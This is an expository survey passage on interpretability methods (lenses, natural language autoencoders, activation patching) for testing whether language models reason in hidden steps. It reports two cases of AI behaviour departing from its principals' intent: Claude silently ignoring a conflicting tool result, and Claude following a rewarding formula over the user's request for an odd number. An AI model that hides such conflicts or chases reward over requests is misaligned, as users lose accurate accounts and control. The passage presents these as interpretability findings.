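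The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the poems and word associations. In those prompts, the next token at the tested positions was a line break or a full stop, so a method that predicts the next token was unlikely to find anything else.

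In a comparison of how well each lens predicted the model's final output, the tuned lens was the best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. But the lenses are good at different things, and the claim that a model reasons through its layers is about its intermediate results rather than its final output.

The lenses' results also depend on depth. In the lowest third of the network, no two lenses gave matching results. From about 38% to 58% of the way up, the Jacobian lens began to find intermediate results that the logit lens mostly missed. Above that, the logit lens found them too, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens quite useful in practice because it captures much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably. Older logit lens results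 therefore still have some value, but when the logit lens finds no intermediate result in the lower half of a network, that is very weak evidence that none is there.

This comparison assumes that the model computes the expected intermediate results. If the model answered some questions by a shortcut, a perfect lens would not show those results and would score lower, while a lens that merely listed words associated with the prompt would score higher. Tests of cause and effect partly address this problem. Removing a J-lens vector on the two-hop questions changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer as predicted more often, in all three Claude models tested. Researchers had already redirected two-hop answers with the logit lens before the Jacobian lens existed, although *Understanding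 AI from the Inside* describes the older lenses as mainly tools for reading.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published a method in May 2026 that isn't limited to lists of words. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the hidden state h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a text z that describes h.
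2. The reconstructor, which has only the first l layers, reads z and nothing else. It produces a vector ĥ that should match h.

Training tries to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean of all h|²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average hidden state.

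Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives a hidden state in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these guesses, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

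In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model began the next, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended with the mouse rhyme instead, which suggests that the description had captured something about the model's plan.

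Other parts of these descriptions are invented. The training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from summer 2026, 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since those are more often true.

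These figures are for claims that researchers can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and a good reconstruction score doesn't show that they are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders trained on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained in the normal way. For the other, Claude was asked to make false statements about the snippets in the preparation stage. The normal autoencoder ended with a reconstruction score of 0.70 and the other with 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal one's claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

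One possible explanation is that both verbalizers usually quoted the last token correctly, and that token may be most of what the reconstructor needs. The project used a small model and less data than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, so its percentages may not carry over to larger models. But it shows that a text can be almost entirely wrong and still contain enough information to rebuild the hidden state.

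The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could produce "spider" before the model under study has computed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer might infer more than the hidden state encodes. They suspect this is less of a problem than for a model given the whole text, because the verbalizer gets only a single vector. This is not very reassuring for two-hop questions, since a single vector could contain all the clues.

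Each of their main autoencoders also read just one layer, about two-thirds of the way up, so it couldn't show how the hidden states changed across layers. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a natural language transcoder, which would describe the difference between the hidden states before and after several layers. This fits the chain-of-thought claim better, because a reasoning step is a change from one state to the next. The transcoder would still use a verbalizer that can produce false descriptions.

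### Checks on a reading

Researchers can easily find a suggestive word after the fact. For a model with 61 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens, a lens reads 1,220 hidden states, and the top ten words from each make 12,200 entries. "Spider", or something close to it, could appear somewhere among them by chance or association. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which word they expect, at which position and how high in the list. Gurnee and colleagues fixed the word and the position in their comparison but accepted any layer.

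Researchers should check whether a word disappears from a lens's output when the model doesn't need it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude the same passage with two different questions. The word "past" appeared in the Jacobian lens's output when they asked when the events took place, but never when they asked for the next word of the passage. This suggests that the output depended on the task and not just on the passage. But Claude also continued the passage in the correct tense, so it must have had the information in some form that the lens didn't show.

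Knowing what the decoder can do by itself is just as important. A linear lens can add up associations, though it can't reason in several steps. If "animal" and "webs" each slightly raise the score for "spider", the two together may make it the lens's top-ranked word before the model has made the connection. One control would be to average hidden states for "animal" and "webs" taken from unrelated sentences and apply the lens to the result. If "spider" ranks first there too, finding it in the lens's output for the original prompt is weak evidence of a reasoning step. A verbalizer needs stricter controls, because it can do much more than add up associations.

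A verbalizer's description is more credible when a different kind of method supports it, especially if the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses derivatives to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

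The hardest test is to change the hidden state and predict what the model will do. This can mislead if the change contains the expected output. In the rabbit experiment, the edited description included the word "mouse", so the edit might have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which the user asked for an odd number but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference to the hidden state. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, although the edit did not specify which number to say.

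## Whether intermediate results appear in the order of the reasoning

For the spider question, the first two premises require that some hidden state encodes "spider" and that "spider" becomes readable at an earlier layer than "8". Yang and colleagues tested both premises in ordinary models, using two-part tasks they designed. Other researchers studied arithmetic and longer chains of facts, and found the expected order in some cases but not others.

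### Tasks with two parts

Each of the 15 tasks combines two operations. Turning "fast" into "Slow" requires finding the antonym and capitalizing it. Another task is to turn "spicy, cowardly, hoop" into "h" by picking the last word in the list and then taking its first letter. To turn "Cenepa River" into "Pérou", the model has to recall the country and translate its name into French.

Every prompt contains five solved examples followed by a new item. The examples give only the input and the final answer, so the model must work out both rules without seeing an intermediate result. Yang and colleagues used 500 prompts per task and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

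A context-masking experiment blocks attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward. Information already fetched from them in lower layers stays in the residual stream, but higher layers can't fetch any more. If the block starts at the bottom layer, the model can't infer the task. If it starts near the top, the model answers correctly. At some depths in between, the model answers "slow", having picked up the rule about opposites but not the rule about capitals.

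As the block starts at higher layers, the model gives the intermediate answer less often and the final answer more often, so the two accuracy curves cross when plotted against the block's starting layer. A "monolithic" process would not produce this crossing.

The crossing curves are good evidence that the model reads the two rules from the examples at different depths, but they don't show when it applies them. Suppose attention fetches the antonym rule at layer 12 and the capitalization rule at layer 15, and the layers above 18 then apply both together. If the context were masked from layer 13 on, the model would have only the antonym rule and would answer "slow". If it were masked from layer 16 on, the model would have both rules. The curves would cross in the same way, even though the network never computes "slow" as a separate step when nothing is masked. Yang and colleagues distinguish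 between learning a rule and executing it, and use context-masking only as evidence about learning.

### Moving a rule to another prompt

A second method, cross-task patching, tests whether the hidden states contain a separate representation of each rule. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the last position over 100 prompts for a two-part task, which gave them one average vector per layer. They then took a prompt for only one of the two parts, with no examples, and replaced its hidden state at one layer with the average vector. If the model now turned "fast" into "slow", the vector had supplied the antonym rule. They scored each part like this:

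strength = (best accuracy with the patch − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy with five examples − accuracy with no examples)

The best accuracy is the accuracy at the layer that worked best. A strength of 1 means that the vector helped as much as five examples, and 0 means that it didn't help at all.

For the six tasks that Yang and colleagues highlight, the average strength in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66. Over all 15 tasks in their full results, the average was about 0.60 in the same model and 0.48 in Mistral-7B. The two parts of a task often scored very differently. When the task was to find a word's opposite and capitalize it, finding the opposite scored 0.92 and capitalizing only 0.24. But capitalizing scored 0.99 when the other part was to choose the last word in a list. Yang and colleagues suggest that the type of task may matter, or that a model may tie the second rule closely to the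 result of the first.

A simpler explanation is that the vector often represents the whole task. The test for capitalizing uses a single word, which is also the last word in a list of one. A model that followed the complete rule, "choose the last word and capitalize it", would pass. With the other task, the complete rule turns "fast" into "Slow" when the test expects "Fast", so the model fails. In all six list tasks, following the complete rule would also pass the test for the second part. In Llama-3.1-8B, the second parts of these tasks scored between 0.94 and 1.01, while no second part in the other nine tasks scored above 0.49.

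The high scores for antonyms and countries are better evidence, because the complete rule would usually give a wrong answer there, such as "Slow" instead of "slow" or "Pérou" instead of "Peru". They suggest that the model represents some first steps separately, but they don't show that it represents them earlier, since the scores come from whichever layer worked best.

### The handoff in the middle layers

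To study when models execute the rules, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt. At every layer, they scored a word by the reciprocal of its rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) and averaged the scores over the prompts. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to name a country's capital in lower case. The score for the intermediate answer (such as "Paris") peaked in the middle layers, and the score for the final answer ("paris") overtook it a few layers later. They describe this sequence as the general pattern in their tasks.

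An ordered chain would produce a handoff, but the choice of words allows other explanations. In five of the 15 tasks, the intermediate and final answers differ only in capitalisation. "Paris" is much more common in ordinary text than "paris", so a hidden state that already represents the French capital may favour the usual spelling until later layers correct it, which would be iterative refinement. In four more, the answers are an English word and its French or Spanish translation, and a model trained largely on English might favour the English word for the same reason. In the remaining six, the intermediate answer is a word in the prompt, which attention could have copied. None of the tasks has an intermediate result like "spider", which is neither in the prompt nor another form of the answer.

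The averages can also hide prompts that have no handoff. Suppose the intermediate answer ranks first in the middle layers for 40 of 100 prompts and below 100th for the other 60. Its average reciprocal rank in those layers is then about 0.4. If the final answer rises late for all 100 prompts, the averaged curves show a clear handoff even though 60 of the prompts have none.

Yang and colleagues also tried context-masking on more realistic prompts from TRACE, a collection of complicated instructions. A typical prompt asks for an introduction to Beijing that contains only objective facts and uses a particular data format. They chose 69 prompts with requirements for content, format and tone, and hid these requirements from a given layer upward in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while leaving the main request visible. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated from 0 to 10 how well the replies met each requirement.

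The ratings for format jumped when the block started between layers 17 and 20, while those for the other two requirements rose more gradually. This suggests the model processes different kinds of instruction at different depths. The result is very weak evidence for a chain of thought, because no requirement depends on the result of another, and the model made a separate forward pass for every token of its reply.

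Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the clear X depends partly on their choice of tasks, which usually combine two very different operations. They expect context-masking to work less well when the operations are similar, and they leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

### A sum with two intermediate results

Arithmetic is a better test of order, because the intermediate results are definite numbers that don't have to resemble the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 without writing any steps. A person would probably compute 21, then 42, then 49.

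*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that a model which can do this kind of arithmetic in a single pass must have some intermediate results, but they need not be the ones a person would use. A model could work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by multiplying out the bracket and adding 8, 34 and 7, without ever computing 21, so finding 21 inside the model is informative.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to follow the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the last position of the prompt. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered by percentage depth in the network. All three numbers were missing from roughly the first third of the network, then rose together until their ranks separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight points (only two measurements) later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

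The three numbers climb together, which doesn't look like a chain. The model might be working on all three at once, or the early part of the climb might only reflect that some two-digit number is coming. Tracking the rank of an unrelated number, such as 33, would help tell these explanations apart. If 33 climbed too, we would learn little about this particular sum from the early climb.

### Checking the order by patching

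An appendix to the paper tests the order with activation patching, which changes part of a hidden state to see how the output changes. Suppose we want the model to continue as if the bracket equaled 30 instead of 21. We average the hidden states over many prompts in which the bracket equals 30, subtract the average over prompts in which it equals 21, and add the difference to the hidden state at one layer. If the later layers use this value, the answer should become 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

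Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of replacement values at every measured layer. Changing the 21 around layer 71 flipped the answer, but changing it at shallower or deeper layers had no effect. Changing the 42 worked around layer 79, and changing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. Changing the 21 at deeper layers presumably had no effect because the layers that use it came earlier.

This is much stronger evidence than the rank curves alone, because the vectors come from averages of hidden states rather than the Jacobian lens, yet indicate the same depths. The model seems to have computed the intermediate results of this sum in the same order as a person would. However, the evidence covers only one type of sum, with numbers that make the steps easy to tell apart.

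The same sum on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the model's steps can differ from the written ones even when the order is the same. The researchers built an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes, and the nodes for 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order. The node for 42 received input from 21 and from a node for "doubled". The graph had no node for the number 2, so the model had apparently merged "times" and "2" into one operation. When the researchers swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

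They also put 63 in two places. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, since 63 + 7 = 70. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, since 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which step it replaced.

The first addition is missing from the graph. The node for 21 appeared with its value already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model did this addition outside J-space. Most of the influence on the answer also came from parts of the hidden states that the lens can't translate into words, so even a correctly ordered list of steps can be far from complete.

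### Arithmetic during another task

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". The lens first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" in deeper layers. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the next token of the sentence. The logit lens also showed "nine" before "seven".

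This result is hard to explain as iterative refinement, at least if that means improving a guess at the next token, because neither "nine" nor "seven" is a plausible continuation of "crook". In a related test, the answer to the calculation reached the Jacobian lens's top five in 95% of trials when the model had nothing else to concentrate on. This figure doesn't measure how often the intermediate result came before the answer.

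The paper's two-hop questions also suggest that the intermediate result comes before the answer, since swapping the intermediate result took effect at shallower layers than swapping the answer. On a question about the colour of Mars, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", whereas a written solution would probably begin with the planet rather than the kind of answer needed.

### A larger sample of sums

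In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) tested many more sums on a much smaller model. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operations, such as 2 + 3 × 3. Llama 3.2-3B answered 4,401 of them correctly. In 2,799 of these (63.6%), the logit lens ranked the intermediate result first in at least one layer, always within layers 16 to 27. Each time, the result reached first place only after the feed-forward part of the layer had added its output, which fits the idea that attention gathers the numbers and the feed-forward part combines them.

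In the other 36.4%, the lens might have missed the intermediate result, or the model might have computed the answer another way. The 63.6% may count some answers as intermediate results. In (2 + 3) × 1, for example, both are 5, so a lens that shows 5 has not necessarily found a separate step. The figure also measures only whether the intermediate result appears, not whether it appears in an earlier layer than the answer.

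The researchers also trained a linear probe, a decoder that predicts a value from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. It predicted the intermediate result well at every layer after the first. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that those layers contain the result, because a linear probe can do much of the arithmetic itself. For two random digits a and b from 1 to 9, the formula 5a + 5b − 25 explains 88% of the variation in a × b, so a probe could predict the product fairly well from a layer that contains only the two digits.

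Information can also appear in order across layers when a problem has only one operation. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) found that four kinds of information about multi-digit additions became readable one after another in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The first was the layout of the sum, which was readable while the correct next token still ranked far from the top. Yan ran similar experiments on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. This kind of order fits broad stages of processing at least as well as it fits a chain of reasoning steps.

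A correct answer doesn't guarantee that a model performed the steps in the right order. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models treated operations as if their order made no difference. This shortcut worked on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

### Longer chains of facts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for the expected order in two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a collection that lists the facts behind each answer. They tested Llama3-8B and the older GPT-J-6B. For the main analysis, they kept only the questions where a model got both the final answer and every separate fact right. This left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions for Llama3-8B.

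Liu and colleagues read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt. This prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder that the hidden state replaces. The model then continues the text, ideally by describing what the hidden state represents. For each person, place or thing in the reasoning chain, they recorded the earliest layer at which the model's continuation named it, both at the last token of the question's subject and at the last token of the whole question.

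The table shows their average results for Llama3-8B before they filtered out doubtful readings. Its last column covers only questions for which both the first middle term and the answer became readable.

| Number of hops | Earliest layer for the first middle term, at the subject | Earliest layer for the answer, at the end of the question | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
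| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

In two-hop questions, the middle term became readable on average more than five layers before the answer, which looks like a chain. Yet the answer came first in over a third of the individual questions. In four-hop questions, even the average order was wrong. At the last token, the four results appeared in exactly the reverse of the expected order, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the third, second and first middle terms at layers 6.1, 13.2 and 19.4.

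These results are weaker evidence against the chain-of-thought reading than they may seem. Patchscopes often produces unreliable text from shallow layers, and common names, such as those of countries, can appear by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after removing the 90% of readings that were least similar to the question. The answer still came first on average in four-hop questions, but only narrowly (5.8 against 5.9). In GPT-J-6B, the first middle term still came before the answer in four-hop questions, with unfiltered averages of 5.4 and 9.5. The 69.8% in the table also comes from only 116 of the 275 four-hop questions, because in the others at least one of the two names never became readable.

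An early answer may also be a guess. A question about a continent has only a few possible answers, so a model could often guess the right one before working out anything else. Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the ones relevant to the question. In their measurements, the answer became much easier to read at the last token in the deeper layers. A chain could still run alongside an early guess and confirm or correct it. But early answers do rule out a strict version of premise 2, in which the answer can't become readable until every earlier step has.

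Other evidence on longer problems is less direct. Curth and colleagues describe earlier research that found no sign that models use later layers to combine partial results when questions have more hops. That research averaged its measurements over every token of the written answers, so it could easily have missed this happening at a single position. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) follows chains of up to 20 hops layer by layer, but in networks that run the same layers repeatedly.

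A model that is allowed to write out its steps may also do much of the work while writing them. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) trained linear probes for every layer and every point in the text on models solving arithmetic problems with several linked variables. The models generally worked out the intermediate results and the final answer while writing their chains of thought, rather than while reading the problem.

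### Limits of rank curves

A rank curve shows the depth at which a lens can read a word, but the model may have computed the result much earlier. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A step that begins and ends in the lowest third would not appear on the curve. Similarly, the absence of 21 from the first third of Claude Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that the model hadn't started computing the sum.

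Even within the useful range, the lens reads some representations more easily than others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions in which small changes grow as they pass through the layers, stay roughly constant from one token position to the next, and have similar effects in different contexts. An intermediate result that the model needs only once, at one position, may have none of these properties. The lens could then miss it, or show it only after later layers had put it in a more widely useful form. Two results could appear in the wrong order if the model computed the first in a form that the lens reads poorly.

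A word's rank also depends on the scores of other words. Suppose a lens gives 21 a score of 5 and 42 a score of 3 at one layer, and scores of 5 and 6 a few layers later. The number 21 drops from first place to second although its score hasn't changed. On a graph of the ranks, 42 seems to replace 21, but both numbers are still in the residual stream, where later layers can use either.

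## Whether later layers use the intermediate results

A lens can show "spider" in an earlier layer than "8" even if the model didn't use "spider" to compute "8". Researchers test premise 3, that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate result, by replacing that result during a forward pass.

### Why a readable result may be a by-product

Models routinely recall facts before the text shows whether they will be needed. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in a commentary included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. At the token "Jordan", the model combines the first name with the surname and looks up what it has learned about the player, including basketball and Chicago. The words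 "plays the sport of" come later, so "Chicago" ends up in the residual stream even though it isn't needed to complete the sentence. The words "spins webs" might likewise call up "spider" whether or not it is needed.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a readable word can affect the result in some tasks and have almost no effect in others. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without saying what language each was in. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's output about equally often in every task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. After the swap, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when a French sentence had been inserted. For those last two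 tasks, the model must have used information about the language in some other form.

The model can use even a single word differently at different layers. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" between 38% and 54% of the way up the model hardly affected its ability to name France. But when the model was supposed to name a different country, the same change made it about five times as likely to say "France" anyway. The "France" vector in these earlier layers therefore helped the model avoid the word, although it looked like the first stage of saying it.

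Activation patching is a good test of whether later layers use an intermediate result only when researchers predict a specific new answer, because almost any large change to the hidden states can spoil an answer. If the model output nonsense instead of "8" after a patch, we would only know that the patch had disturbed it. The model is much less likely to answer "6" by accident after we replace "spider" with "ant".

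### Swapping the middle term

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and used a coordinate swap to exchange "spider" for "ant" at every token position. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's most likely output in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

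The method also worked on intermediate results that are not facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to use "fight" as the rhyme and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". Merely making the model more likely to say "light" would not explain why the earlier word "coming" changed to "morning" to suit it.

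In a third test, the model saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt said that the outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice and to answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for these words changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. "Switch" has no special connection with the letter B, which was the right answer only because the previous choice was A. Nanda found this experiment particularly compelling and had no good alternative explanation for the result.

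The evidence from translation is less clear. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". The model may have found the opposite in English and then translated it. But Nanda points out that an English word and its Chinese translation probably have similar vectors, so swapping the English words may also change the Chinese ones directly.

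### Could the swap carry the answer with it?

The same problem could affect two-hop questions. If the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8", and the one for "ant" a little of "6", the swap could change the answer without any later layer looking up the number of legs. Nanda describes a version of this in which the model doesn't need a second step. To find the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and get Paris directly.

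A toy model shows how well this could imitate a chain. Suppose each hidden state has four numbers, which stand for French, Chinese, country and capital. The word vectors are:

| Word | French | Chinese | Country | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Champagne" adds (1, 0, 0, 0) to the hidden state and "capital city" adds (0, 0, 0, 1), in either order or both at once. The sum, (1, 0, 0, 1), gives Paris a score of 2, France and Beijing 1 each, and China 0, so the model outputs "Paris" without looking up the capital of France.

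A coordinate swap of France for China subtracts one France vector from this state and adds one China vector. This gives (0, 1, 0, 1), so the model answers "Beijing", as if it had looked up the capital of China. Swapping the answers, Paris for Beijing, gives the same hidden state. The two swaps are therefore equally effective at every layer.

If the model computes the answer from the intermediate result, swapping the intermediate result should work only before the later layers have used it, while swapping the answer should work later. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 percent. This is good evidence against the toy model as a general explanation. However, the comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, and the median doesn't rule out individual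 questions that work like the toy model.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the part of the hidden state that the lens can read is the part that later layers use. They made a second representation of each intermediate result without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged hidden states over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate results. Varying the questions should keep any one answer from dominating the average. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted on 90 two-hop prompts.

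| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

In the last test, the researchers kept resetting the relevant J-space coordinates to their values from the normal run. This prevented later layers from using the new remainder to write the new concept into J-space. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had apparently passed through J-space.

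The small readable part therefore influences these answers much more than its size suggests. But the 6% may understate the remainder's effect in a normal run. The test holds the J-space part at its original values, so that part still represents the original country while the remainder represents a different one. The J-space part could determine the answer when the two conflict, even if both parts normally contribute to it.

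### Removing the readable part

A swap tests one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, because removing the answer itself would have made the test meaningless. Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of the two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to near zero under the heaviest of three versions of this ablation.

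The ablation impaired some abilities much more than others. Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected the model's scores for judging whether sentences were grammatical, classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions. It disturbed next-token predictions on ordinary text much less than it disturbed two-hop answers. Performance on arithmetic word problems also fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

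The ablation shows that the model needs something in J-space to answer two-hop questions, but that may not be the middle term. The ten vectors removed at each position could also include concepts such as "color", which represent what the question asks for. Performance on translation, trivia questions and sonnet writing also fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, even though a trivia question often requires only one fact. The swaps are better evidence for premise 3 because each swap should produce a particular new answer if the premise is true.

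### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In an earlier study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used different tools to trace both a two-step route and a shortcut in the same answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". They built a replacement model that used the original model's attention patterns but imitated its feed-forward parts with 30 million features, many of which stand for recognizable concepts. They then drew an attribution graph of these features.

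In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated another group of features, which made the model more likely to name a capital. Together with the Texas features, this group led to "Austin". But the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" that skipped Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model performed two-step reasoning in this example and that this reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning.

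The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while the "say a capital" features stayed largely the same, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results show that the Texas and "say a capital" features are separable and that the model uses both to produce its answer.

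Suppressing Dallas cuts off both routes to Austin, so it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed. Swapping the middle term separates the two routes better. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. Dallas was still in the prompt, but the model answered "Sacramento", so the direct connection between Dallas and Austin was too weak to preserve the original answer.

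This doesn't measure each route's share in an ordinary run, since the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. They had to activate these features more strongly to change the answer when the replacement was not a US state. We also can't infer from the Dallas example how common this mixture of routes is, because it was one of their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

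### The shortcut objection

The direct connection from Dallas to Austin illustrates a general objection to research on hidden reasoning. If the subject of a question and its answer appeared together often enough in training, the model may be able to answer without the middle term.

Some of the early work on two-hop questions, including the study of Llama-2 models that often left the middle term unused, did not rule this out. Members of the same team, who are not the group that designed the two-part tasks, then tried to remove shortcuts from the questions. Their follow-up is Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

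One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year, 1984, and then recall that the United States hosted the Games. But it might just associate the American actor with the United States. Or it might ignore her name and guess "United States" because those words often follow "the country of". Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

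They built a new set of 7,232 questions, called SOCRATES, in which the starting name and the answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. Since most developers don't publish their training data, this collection stood in for the text that the models had actually seen. When testing a model, the researchers also excluded questions that it might have been able to guess without the starting name. Their main measure was latent composability:

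latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

The model had to answer without writing the middle term. This measure distinguishes failing to combine two facts from not knowing one of them.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The best models scored over 80% when the middle term was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They scored only about 5–6% when the middle term was a year. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. When models wrote out a chain of thought, they scored much higher, and their scores varied less between types of question.

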